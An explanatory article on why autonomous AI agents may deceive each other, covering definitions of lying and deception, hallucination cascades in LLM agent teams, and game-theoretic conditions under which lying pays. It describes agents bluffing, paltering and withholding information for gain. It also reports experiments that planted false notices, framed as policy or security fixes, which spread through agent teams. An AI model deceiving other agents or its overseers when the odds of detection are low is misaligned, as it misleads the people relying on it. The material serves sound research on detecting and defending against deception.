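# Why autonomous AI agents might deceive one another, by accident or to pursue their own goals

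## What counts as one agent deceiving another?

An autonomous agent is a computer program or robot that takes in information, chooses actions and can send messages without a person dictating each step. Some agents bid in auctions, while others arrange meetings or steer machines around a warehouse. A growing number are language-model agents, whose choices and messages come from a large language model (a program that has learned to write text from a vast body of examples). Several agents that interact form a multi-agent system. They coordinate largely through messages, which can be as short as a price or as long as a paragraph of English. An agent that acts on a false message can pay for goods that never arrive or turn down a contract it should have taken.

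An agent may pass on a falsehood because its own information is wrong, or because it has a goal that another agent's false belief would serve. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. A self-interested agent acts to raise its own expected score, though that score often just reflects what its owner wants. Private information is something that one agent knows and the agent it deals with cannot observe.

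*Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin's text of a 1993 lecture, illustrates both terms with two delivery agents that meet at a post office, each with a sack of letters to deliver around town. They may swap letters before setting out. An agent's utility from a swap is the distance it saves, so an agent whose round shrinks from five miles to three gains a utility of 2. If the sacks are opaque, their contents are private information, and each agent has to take the other's word for what is inside.

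### One designer or many

The same lecture divides the field in two. In distributed problem solving, one organization designs all the agents and can set their preferences before the system starts, so it builds in any behavior it finds to be good for the whole system. In what Rosenschein and Zlotkin called multi-agent systems (the term now usually covers both cases), the agents come from different designers and work for different people. In their example, one person's hand-held digital assistant comes from IBM and another's from Apple, and each tries to get its own owner the better schedule. Nobody can adjust the goals of all the agents, so the most a designer can do is set rules of interaction that make good conduct in an agent's interest.

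Designers of earlier systems had assumed that the agents shared a common interest. Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth dropped that assumption in a 1985 paper, *Deals Among Rational Agents*. According to an account of early research at the Hebrew University, they also coined the name "benevolent agents" for the agents in those earlier systems.

Lying for gain occurs mainly in systems with many designers. When all the agents share one utility function, a lie that leads the receiver to act wrongly lowers the sender's score too, so the sender ordinarily gains nothing by lying. When agents are scored separately, the sender can gain while the receiver loses. One of the delivery agents in the lecture hides a letter from its partner before they divide the work, and travels 2 units as a result. Had it been honest, a coin toss would have decided whether it travelled 8 units or none. Lying for gain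 can also arise under a single designer, who may score agents separately or train them into goals that nobody chose. Honest error needs no conflict of goals and occurs in both kinds of system.

Agents with different designers can also deceive one another without anyone having bad intentions. Castelfranchi's *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, whose argument appeared in a journal as *Artificial liars* (2000), lists deceptions that a respectable owner would want. A secure database may have to give an unauthorised program a cover story, and a buying agent should not reveal the most its owner would pay.

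Most dealings mix shared and opposed interests. The textbook chapter *Multiagent Systems* describes a range from full cooperation, where all agents share one utility function, to pure competition. Its example of the many cases in between is two neighbouring shops that both want a clean street but compete for the same customers. A buyer and a supplier also fall in between, since both want a sale but only the buyer suffers if the goods come late.

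### Four answers to one question

Suppose a buying agent asks a supplier's agent whether it can deliver 200 pumps by Friday. The supplier's agent checks its stock record and replies. Here are four ways the exchange could go.

| Reply | What the sender believes | What is the case | What the sender is after | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | The pumps are in stock | They are in stock | An order it can fill | A true answer |
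| "Yes" | The pumps are in stock | They went out yesterday and the record is out of date | An order it can fill | Honest error |
| "Yes" | There are no pumps until next week | There are no pumps until next week | The order, whether or not it can fill it | A lie |
| "Every order this month has arrived within two days" | The sentence is true, but there are no pumps until next week | Exactly that | The order, whether or not it can fill it | A misleading truth |

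The buyer ends up with a false belief in the last three rows. The sender shares that belief only in the second row, where it comes from an honest error, so that row is the accidental route. The lie and the misleading truth belong to the self-interested route. The first three replies are the same word, so the buyer can't tell an error from a lie by the reply alone, and distinguishing them is a separate problem.

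The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that the person believe it. The statement need not be false. If the supplier's agent answers "yes" while believing the shelves are empty, it has lied, even if the answer is true because a customer returned 200 pumps overnight. A lie also need not be believed, but deception occurs only if someone ends up with a false belief. Deception does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. Someone can deceive with a carefully chosen truth (called a palter), with silence, or by packing a suitcase so that a watching thief thinks they are going away.

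Writers have long disagreed about whether honest error counts as deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some who hold that a person can deceive inadvertently or by mistake, and others who insist that deceiving is always intentional and use "mislead" for unintentional cases. The term "accidental deception" for the second row of the table follows the looser usage. It describes the effect on the receiver without implying that the sender intended it.

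The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to believe the addressee is a person, which is awkward for computing. The encyclopedia gives robots, dogs and goldfish as examples of things nobody can lie to. Work on agents drops this requirement and keeps the others. The definition of deception is easier to apply to programs because the target only has to be capable of having beliefs, though it is still difficult to say what a program's "belief" could be.

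### A definition that behaviour can test

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, define deception only by what agents do and would do. A structural causal game is a diagram of a situation whose arrows show what influences what. The points it connects are chance events, agents' decisions and agents' utilities. Each agent has a policy, a rule for deciding based on what it can observe, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Because the diagram records causes, one can ask what an agent would have done if it had known something more, or if its action had made no difference.

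Their small example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target agent sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if it is not attacked, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The target gets 1 point only if it attacks a weak signaller or does not attack a strong one.

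Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller that retreats then earns 1, because it does what suits it but is attacked. It would earn 2 by defending, so it defends, as a strong one does, and the target never sees a retreat. The target does best not to attack a signaller that defends, and this choice is right nine times in ten. Neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The bluff raises the signaller's average payoff from 2.8 to 2.9 and lowers the target's from 1 to 0.9.

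To call this deception, Ward and colleagues need belief and intention, and they define both through behaviour.

- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. The target holds back just as it would against a known strong signaller, and would attack a known weak one. So it believes the signaller is strong, and one time in ten it is wrong.
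- An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting. Had the target been certain to hold back anyway, a weak signaller would have retreated and collected 3. It defended in order to prevent the attack.

A sender, then, deceives a receiver when the sender intends to bring about the receiver's decision, the receiver believes something false, and the sender does not believe it. A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions.

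Honest error does not count as deception, and the paper gives one example where the sender's belief is wrong and another where the message is corrupted. In the first, a tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99 per cent accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire means the player to accept the call but also believes it, so the third condition fails. The same applies to the supplier's agent with the stale stock record. In the second example, a submarine truthfully signals the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message on the way. The sender meant to influence the receiver but not to give it a false belief, so this is not deception either.

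An earlier definition shows why those conditions are there. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, defined an incentive to deceive without mentioning belief or intention. Roughly, a sender had one if its policy influenced the receiver's choice and the receiver would have chosen differently on seeing the facts for itself. This definition covered a system that is scored on precision and so reports a diamond's position in coordinates no human can read, leaving its overseer unsure whether the diamond is still in the vault. It also covered a system that blocks an intelligence report it has not read. Ward and colleagues saw this breadth as a strength where safety is critical, because a system without such an incentive is not deceptive in any sense. But they also wanted to distinguish deceiving on purpose from deceiving as a side effect, and an honest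 agent, which signals what it believes, from a truthful one, which signals what is true.

The 2023 definition covers misleading truths, because none of its three conditions requires a false statement. In the war game, for example, nobody states anything. The supplier's agent that boasts of its delivery times meets all three conditions: it wants the order, it leaves the buyer with a false belief about Friday, and it does not share that belief. Silence also qualifies when the agent chose it for its effect.

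An experimenter can test the "would have" clauses on software by running the agent again. If the experimenter corrects the supplier's stock record, repeats the question and gets a "no", the agent had believed its false "yes". If the agent said "yes" when its record accurately showed empty shelves, the experimenter can repeat the question with the order guaranteed whatever the agent replies. If the answer changes to "no", the agent had said "yes" to win the order. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) wrote a program that runs such a check through every possible state of a small game. They warn that exhaustive checking may become intractable in larger games.

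The definition fits the war game imperfectly. The target knows that one defender in ten is weak, so its estimate of the odds is right, and the bluff has only deprived it of information. It has a false belief only if acting as if certain counts as belief, and Ward and colleagues concede that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may be less precise than a graded one. A signaller that always defends also behaves the same whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength, although it has observed it. It meets the third condition only because that condition requires the sender to lack a belief. This is useful because it means that a supplier's agent that always answers "yes" without checking the stock record can count as a deceiver when it does so to win orders. Philosophers have similarly argued that a man who assures a friend that a bridge is safe,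 with no idea whether it is, deceives the friend if the bridge is dangerous.

### Can a program without understanding deceive?

None of this requires the sender to have a theory of mind, meaning an ability to represent what others believe and want. Ward and colleagues say they deliberately avoid the question of theory of mind, though many writers think it has to be addressed.

In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, Heather Roff describes a dilemma. If deception requires intent, an AI can truly deceive only if it has a theory of mind, because intent requires one. If deception doesn't require intent, a great many existing agents can deceive, since agents in multi-agent systems can learn to hide resources or give out false information without understanding what deception is.

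Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, defines deception as an intentional process by which one agent makes another believe what the first believes to be false, in pursuit of an ulterior goal. Sarkadi reserves the term "fully autonomous deceptive agent" for machines that have deceptive motives and can reason about how their messages change other minds. This excludes "mindless" chatbots that follow a script written to fool people, and "clueless" language models that produce sentences with no sense of what they mean. Castro (2021), in *Lying, computers and self-awareness*, goes further and argues, against a 1976 analysis by John Morris, that no computer can lie insofar as it is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). A liar has to know that it is lying, and Castro holds that a Turing machine cannot represent that knowledge about itself.

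By contrast, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that deception can occur without anyone intending it. Writing about social robots, they say that a person who believes a robot cares about them is deceived, even if nobody meant them to believe it. They are responding to Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who had defined deception as the intentional creation of false beliefs.

These positions are closer than they sound. Sarkadi's definition and that of Ward and colleagues have almost the same parts: an intention, a false belief in the receiver, and a sender that does not hold that belief. They differ over whether "intention" and "belief" refer to something inside the agent or to a pattern in its behavior. Castro's argument, even if sound, concerns lying, and an agent can deceive without lying. The Sharkeys' broad usage suits questions about harm, because the buyer is left without pumps whatever the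 supplier's agent intended. It is poorly suited to questions about remedies, because updating the stock record would fix an honest error but would not stop an agent from lying.

For agents that deal with other agents, the behavioural reading is more useful. Experimenters can apply it to both a simple learning program and a language-model agent, and can use it to distinguish error from strategy without first settling what machines understand. But the test applies only to agents, which Sahbane and colleagues define as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. An automatic reply that promises Friday delivery to every enquirer would not, so if anyone is deceiving the buyer, it is whoever wrote the reply. A more serious limit, which Ward and colleagues acknowledge, is that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour at all. Two agents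 can send the same false "yes" for different reasons, and an experimenter who never varies the stock record or the reward cannot tell those reasons apart.

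## How can an agent mislead others without meaning to?

The clearest case is the supplier's agent, which reported what its out-of-date stock record showed. Noise has the same effect when, for example, a warehouse robot's camera misreads a label and the robot tells the others that a shelf holds filters when it holds valves.

An agent can also mislead others with accurate data if it lacks some of the relevant facts. Suppose the stock record correctly shows 200 pumps, but a second sales agent has promised 150 of them to a hospital and keeps that order in its own file. The first agent's "yes" is then false, and it has no way of finding out. Designers often build systems in which agents see only some of the information. In one of the teams of language-model agents that Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assembled for *From Spark to Fire*, the reviewer reports to a manager and never reads the other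 workers' messages directly. If the manager leaves out a worker's caveat, the reviewer approves work it would otherwise have questioned.

Relaying a message can introduce errors too. A warehouse agent writes that the pumps are probably in stock, based on yesterday's record. The sales agent enters "in stock" in the team's shared notes, and the dispatch agent books a lorry. No agent has lied, but the sales agent left out "probably", so agents that read only the notes can't tell that the stock was uncertain.

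Shared notes cause a second problem. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents store an early error as an assumption and later mistake it for corroboration. Suppose the buyer starts at even odds and the stock record is right four times in five. One report from the record should raise the buyer's estimate to 80 per cent, and three independent reports of that quality would raise it to 98 per cent. But if the warehouse, sales and dispatch agents all took their answer from the same record, the buyer has heard one report three times and should still be at 80 per cent.

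Language-model agents also make errors by hallucinating, which means producing a specific and plausible answer that has no basis. Whether this is honest error in the strict sense is debatable, since that requires the sender to believe what it says. Li and colleagues point out that a model's internal workings make it hard to tell whether it believes a claim, is repeating it or has hallucinated it. Hallucination still counts as accidental when the agent has nothing to gain from the receiver's mistake.

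### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions on 42 topics test both what a model knows and whether it recognises what it does not know. Tests that don't penalise wrong answers encourage guessing, because a guess sometimes earns a point and declining to answer never does. This benchmark deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining.

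The relevant measure is the "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 per cent at its maximum effort setting. In late October the rate was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rate can also vary with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11 per cent at high effort and 4 per cent at medium.

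These rates cover only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The most accurate model on the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79 per cent of all the questions correctly, so even if it guessed whenever it didn't know, it would be wrong on only 21 per cent. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8 per cent. But for an agent that has to act on another agent's answers, one that declines when it doesn't know is much easier to work with than one that knows a little more and guesses.

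Many agents can look things up, which should lower these rates in practice but does not remove the problem, because a model needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context means the Model Context Protocol, a standard by which agents call outside tools. A model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong term.

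### Confident and wrong

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) uses the term "confident-wrong" fault for an incorrect answer that is fluent, well-formed and gives no sign of doubt. In the paper's example, a planning agent assembling a contract review hands the summary of the indemnification clauses, which settle who pays for a loss, to an agent it found in a public directory. That agent's small, cheap model writes good legal prose but loses track of which party indemnifies which. The summary arrives promptly and in the right format, and the planner copies it into the final document.

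A confident wrong answer is harder to notice than other faults. A crashed agent does not reply, a slow one misses its deadline, and one that refuses a task says so. The planner can detect a confident wrong answer only by testing the agent on a task with a known answer, asking another agent to judge the result, or checking that the result meets a required condition. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a component may send any message at all. Standard defences against such faults assume that there is an adversary and that components fail independently. Mittal argues that neither assumption suits these agents, because their wrong answers are "faithful reports of mistaken beliefs" and agents with similar training tend to fail on the same inputs. These shared failures also make voting among agents less useful.

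It would help somewhat if agents stated how sure they were. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, sorted agents' answers by confidence and found that 74 per cent were accurate in the lowest group and 90 per cent in the highest. But the models differed in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an average confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.92, while GPT-5.3 had a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of only 0.78. A receiver who relied on stated confidence alone would trust the two models about equally.

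An agent's description of itself can also become false without anyone editing it. Under the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a standard for delegating tasks between agents, a published entry lists a skill's name, function, inputs and outputs, but has no field for how often the result is right or when anyone last checked. If the provider replaces the underlying model, the entry stays the same while the quality changes, and callers keep relying on what they learned about the old model. Mittal calls this drift. Some providers overstate their skills on purpose, but drift can happen even when the provider sincerely thinks the new model is better.

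Delegation compounds these errors. Suppose the planner asks agent A to extract the obligations in a contract, A asks B to summarise the clauses, and B asks C to resolve the cross-references. Each agent is right 85 per cent of the time, and the final answer is right only if all three are. The chance that all three are right is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 per cent. With ten such agents it would be about 20 per cent.

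The 85 per cent figure is an illustration, as the paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements. The multiplication also assumes that the agents fail independently, an assumption Mittal rejects when discussing Byzantine faults. The chain would be right 85 per cent of the time if all three agents failed on the same 15 per cent of contracts, but only 55 per cent of the time if no two failed on the same contract. Shared weaknesses therefore make a chain somewhat more reliable than the multiplication suggests, although they make voting less reliable. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that C notices and corrects B's mistake.

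### A model of how one error spreads

In the contract example, each result moves along the chain once. But in many teams the agents read one another's messages repeatedly, so a false statement can reach the same agent several times through different agents. This is an error cascade, which Xie and colleagues model with mathematics from epidemiology.

They follow a single false statement, such as the wrong version of a software package, through a group of agents. An agent has adopted the statement if its output asserts it or depends on it. Quoting the statement in order to reject it does not count. Each agent *i* has an adoption probability *sᵢ* between 0 and 1. In every round, each adopter that the agent listens to gets one chance to pass the error on, and succeeds with probability β, the passing rate. An agent that holds the error drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate, which covers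 forgetting, self-correction and outside checks. Together these give the agent's adoption probability in the next round:

next *sᵢ* = (1 − δ) × *sᵢ* + (1 − *sᵢ*) × [1 − the product of (1 − β × *sⱼ*) over every agent *j* that *i* listens to]

The first part is the chance that the agent already held the error and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the error but got it from at least one of the others.

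If five agents all read one another and one of them starts out wrong, average adoption of the error is 20 per cent. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for this arrangement. Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from a wrong agent in one round, and δ is the chance that a wrong agent drops it. After one round, the first agent still holds the error with probability 0.975 and each of the other four holds it with probability 0.37, so the average is about 49 per cent. In the second round, an agent that has not yet adopted the error could get it from any of the other four, so its chance of adopting it rises from 37 to about 59 per cent. Average adoption reaches 78 per cent after that round and 92 per cent after the third.

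Whether a rare error grows or dies out also depends on the spectral radius, ρ, of the communication graph (the map of who reads whom). If every agent forwards each copy of a message to all its readers and keeps none, ρ is the factor by which the number of copies grows per round in the long run. With five agents that all read one another, each copy becomes four, so ρ is 4. In a star, four outer agents exchange messages only with a hub. The hub turns one copy into four, one for each outer agent, and the outer agents then send all four back. The number of copies at the hub therefore quadruples every two rounds, so ρ is 2.

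While the error is rare, agents seldom hear it from two sources at once, so each round multiplies total adoption by roughly 1 − δ + βρ. Adoption therefore grows if βρ is greater than δ. In the example, the multiplier is 0.975 + 0.37 × 4, or 2.455, which raised the average from 20 to 49 per cent. Adoption grew by a smaller factor in the second round because fewer agents were left to mislead.

The condition does not predict how an error spreads in the short term through a one-way chain. Copies of the error move down the chain and drop off the end, so ρ is 0 and βρ can never exceed δ, however readily agents believe one another. The condition therefore implies that no error ever grows in a chain. Yet with the values fitted for a chain, β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, and the first agent wrong, average adoption under the full formula rises from 20 to 38 and then 57 per cent in two rounds. The condition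 describes the long run, in which the model's chain does recover because no agent passes the error back to the first, but recovery is too slow to help a team that finishes its work in five rounds.

Xie and colleagues do not discuss this, although they test the model on a one-way chain, among other shapes. They report the margin between βρ and δ for a star and for a fully connected group, and they describe the risk indicator derived from the condition as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor. The designer of an agent pipeline should not be reassured by the condition and should run the full formula instead.

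### What the fitted values measure

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in a group of five agents and ran the group for five rounds, repeating this 20 times for each arrangement. They counted an agent as infected once its output contained the exact codeword. The shape of each arrangement determines its spectral radius, given below.

| Arrangement | Spectral radius | Passing rate β | Recovery rate δ | Agents infected at the end |
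|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with a central hub | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with a few links back, drawn at random | 0 to 1.7, depending on the draw | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Agents that all read one another have by far the lowest passing rate, but each can get the codeword from four others, so nearly all end up with it. The model's curves fit the data closely, but a codeword has no meaning, so the experiment measures how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they accept a false statement. The fitting procedure also starts every agent at the average rate observed in the first round instead of placing the error in one agent. β therefore summarizes a whole curve, and the worked example above illustrates the model but does not reproduce the experiment.

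In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice saying that a data source had moved. They tested this in six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. In five, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89 per cent had. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-control agent, but these did not reliably stop the spread.

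How far the error spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two star-shaped teams, a notice planted in the hub reached every agent. A notice planted in an outer worker reached 16 per cent of the agents in one framework and 10 per cent in the other, because it could spread only if the hub adopted it.

These results are close to a worst case because the notice was in the agent's standing instructions, which language models generally follow, rather than in a message from a colleague, which the agent might doubt. When the researchers put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it affected the team's final product in fewer than 12 per cent of cases in nearly every combination of framework and task, with one outlier at 47 per cent. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, the figure rose to between 77 and 100 per cent in every framework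 except CrewAI, where it was between 32 and 52 per cent. The researchers were simulating an attack, but an honest agent can do the same damage by citing an out-of-date policy.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse the longer they last, because later work builds on them. They intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step and counted the rounds of contaminated work up to that point, finding 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 respectively. This is thin evidence, because more contaminated work would build up before a later intervention even if errors were always equally easy to correct. They propose a defence that traces each claim back through the messages to its origin.

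### Two studies of hallucination between agents

In the experiments with planted notices and codewords, researchers chose an error and tracked what happened to it. Two studies from June 2026 looked at hallucinated claims more broadly, and in both, communication between agents sometimes reduced the errors.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 short chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything earlier agents had written, then wrote its own answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for hallucination, using a set of reference facts and a language model as judge.

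The average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. Between one agent and the next, 35 per cent of the tracked claims were corrected and another 19 per cent became less misleading. About 21 per cent were hallucinations that stayed unchanged, and 7 per cent got worse.

The correction also lowered factual accuracy in the three-agent chains from 0.789 to 0.769. About 15 per cent of the tracked claims were either deleted by the next agent or changed from true to false. A later agent that cuts every doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score but also removes some true statements.

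The main comparison also mixes the effects of model and position. The averages for each model show that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote last in the three-agent chains, so the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 compares two different models as well as two positions. A further test with the models in other orders helps to separate the two effects. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, against 0.417 for an agent working alone, which matches GPT-5.3's average as first writer. On that comparison, reading two other agents' drafts improved the score by lowering it 0.08 or 0.09, not much more than half of the headline fall of 0.15.

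The other study, by Jamshidi alone, used six agents built on three different models. The agents answered 1,317 general-knowledge questions, most of them from a set designed to trigger common misconceptions, and read one another's answers over five rounds. The study measured spread by dividing the hallucination rate in the last round by the rate in the first, so a value above 1 means that hallucinations became more common.

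With no interference they did not grow. One table in the paper gives a ratio of 0.94 and another gives 1.00, and the hallucination rate was below 2 per cent in both. Growth appeared when the researcher tampered with the system:

- When one agent fed false claims into the first round, the ratio was 1.28.
- When two agents fed in false claims that agreed with each other, it was 1.12.
- When the component that checks claims was biased towards accepting false ones, it was 1.45.

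The tampering was deliberate, but the agents that passed on the false claims had no part in it, so they spread them unintentionally.

The network's shape also affected the ratio under tampering. It was 1.18 in a ring, where each agent hears only from its neighbours, 1.37 when every agent read every other, and 1.45 in a network where a few agents have most of the connections. The ring again shows that errors can rise even below the growth threshold. By the study's estimate, each false claim in the ring led to fewer than one further adoption (0.86), so errors should have declined, but they rose by 18 per cent. One possible reason is that agents keep producing new errors while the old ones fade.

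Although errors grew between rounds, the group still did slightly better than a single agent. Without any defence, the six agents had a hallucination rate of 0.118 and an accuracy of 0.812, compared with 0.131 and 0.791 for the single agent, but they used six times as much text.

### When exchange corrects errors

Almost every team came to accept the outdated notice, while hallucinated claims about photosynthesis and black holes tended to diminish. The most likely explanation is that the receiving agents could check the scientific claims but not the notice. A second language model can compare a claim about photosynthesis with what it learned in training, and in the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues ran, it also had the original question. Its training doesn't cover whether a company moved its data last week. None of these studies tested this difference directly, but it fits their results,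 and it suggests that discussion among agents helps least with the kind of error that opened this section. If the stock record is the only evidence about the pumps, ten more agents discussing it will not reveal that the pumps left the warehouse yesterday.

It also helps if agents make different mistakes. Xie and colleagues accept that teams filter out independent errors well, and attribute the problem to agents reusing each other's text. Agents that answer separately before comparing notes bring several pieces of evidence to the discussion, but they may bring only one if they all start from the first agent's draft. Using different models should make shared blind spots less likely, although the order test shows that which model writes last also matters.

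Checking is only as reliable as the agent doing it. In Jamshidi's experiment, when one agent injected false claims, the share that other agents adopted fell from 18 per cent in the first round to 15 per cent in the second. When the checker was at fault, the share rose from 17 to 18 per cent. A faulty checker does more harm than another faulty agent because the other agents treat its approval as evidence. A hub that relays everyone's messages is in a similar position, as is the shared stock record, which every agent consults and none can verify independently.

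## When does lying pay an agent that has its own goals?

An agent with a utility function sends whichever message leads to its highest expected score, and that is often the true one. Economists study this choice as "cheap talk", meaning messages that don't in themselves lower the sender's score, that bind nobody, and that the receiver can't check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) assumes a speaker who tells the truth only when doing so serves its interests, and shows that such a speaker can still be worth listening to.

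The speaker is Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer, Rayco, thinks high and low ability are equally likely and can give her a demanding job or an undemanding one. In one version, Sally wants the job that suits her. In the other, the demanding job pays better, so she wants it whatever her ability. The table gives Sally's payoff first, then Rayco's.

| Sally's ability | Job she gets | She wants the job that suits her | She always wants the demanding job |
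|---|---|---|---|
| High | Demanding | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| High | Undemanding | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Low | Demanding | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Low | Undemanding | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

The versions differ only in what a low-ability Sally gets from the demanding job. When Sally wants the job that suits her, falsely claiming high ability would get her 0 instead of 1, so she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. When she always wants the demanding job, the same lie would get her 2 instead of 1 if Rayco believed it. But Rayco expects every applicant to claim high ability, so it learns nothing from the claim and relies on the even odds that she has high or low ability. At those odds, the demanding job is worth 0.5 to Rayco on average and the undemanding one 1.5, so Rayco gives everyone the undemanding job. A low-ability Sally therefore gains nothing by lying, and a high-ability Sally gets 0 even though she told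 the truth.

A lie therefore benefits the sender only if the receiver has some reason to believe it, and the presence of honest senders can provide one. Suppose some low-ability applicants always tell the truth. With these payoffs, Rayco will give the demanding job to applicants who claim high ability if more than three-quarters of them have it. The share exceeds three-quarters when more than two-thirds of low-ability applicants are honest, and each of the others then gains a point by lying. Likewise, the bluff in Ward and colleagues' war game works because nine in ten defenders really are strong. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) describes a similar result by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken, in which biased senders become more credible and have more opportunities to deceive if some senders share the receiver's interests.

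### Four conditions

In the pump example, the supplier's agent can profit from a false "yes" only under certain conditions.

- It has private information. A buyer that can read the stock record has no need to ask.
- Its interests diverge from the buyer's. If the supplier earns money only when the pumps arrive on Friday, an order it can't fill is worthless to it.
- The buyer's action matters to it. A buyer that is only collecting answers for a survey will order nothing either way.
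- There is little chance that the buyer will check.

Lying pays only if the chance of detection is low enough, and how low depends on the stakes. Suppose a supplier's agent gains 10 if its lie goes unnoticed and loses 40 if the buyer catches it. With a 10% chance of detection, the agent gains 5 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40). With a 30% chance, it loses 5 on average. The lie pays as long as the chance of detection is below 20%.

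Reliable checking doesn't remove every reason to mislead. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with another family of models, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which information is verifiable and agents can withhold it but cannot lie. An agent can gain by withholding information even where it wouldn't gain by lying. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for one particular task or as a highly paid manager who chooses the task. If she keeps quiet, Rayco's best choice is to make her manager, which gives her a payoff of 3. If she tells the truth, Rayco hires her for the right task and she gets 2. If she lies, it hires her for the wrong task and she gets 1.

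### What a message is worth to its sender

The computer scientists Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure that a program can follow. They applied it to honesty and trust in a 1993 paper and gave a more general version in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments* (2001). They treat sending a message like any other action:

value of a message = expected utility of the sender's best action after sending it − expected utility of its best action before

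The agent sends the message with the highest value, and stays silent if no message has a value above zero. The formula for that value doesn't include whether the message is true. If two agents are assembling a bicycle, an accurate remark about the temperature of Alpha Centauri is worth zero because it won't change what either agent does. A message in a language the hearer doesn't understand is also worth zero.

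To work out the "after" part, the sender needs a model of what the receiver knows, wants and expects others to do. The 2001 paper illustrates this with two robots, R1 and R2, on a joint mission to gather observations. An observation from point P1, which is nearer to R1, is worth 2. One from P2, which is nearer to R2, is worth 4. Each robot has a travel penalty of 1 for going to its nearer point and 2 for going to the other. R1's utility is the value of everything the pair observes, minus its own travel penalty. Trees stand between R2 and P2, so R1 puts the chance that R2 knows about P2 at only 10 per cent.

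If R2 doesn't know about P2, it will stay where it is, because the trip to P1 would lose it as much utility as the observation would gain. R1's best plan is to go to P2 itself, for a utility of 4 − 2 = 2, since going to P1 would bring only 1.4 on average. If R1 tells R2 about P2 and R2 believes it, R2 goes to P2 and R1 goes to P1. R1's utility is then 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, which is 3 more than it would get without the message.

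R2 can decide whether to believe the message by considering what R1 would gain if it were false. If there were nothing at P2, R2 would make a wasted trip and R1 would observe from P1 for a utility of 1, the same as if it had sent no message. R1 would gain nothing by lying, so R2 has no reason to suspect a lie. The same reasoning applies to the first example in the 1993 paper, where a true message about a goal that the other agent cannot see is worth 2 to its sender. The receiver believes the message because a false one would gain the sender nothing.

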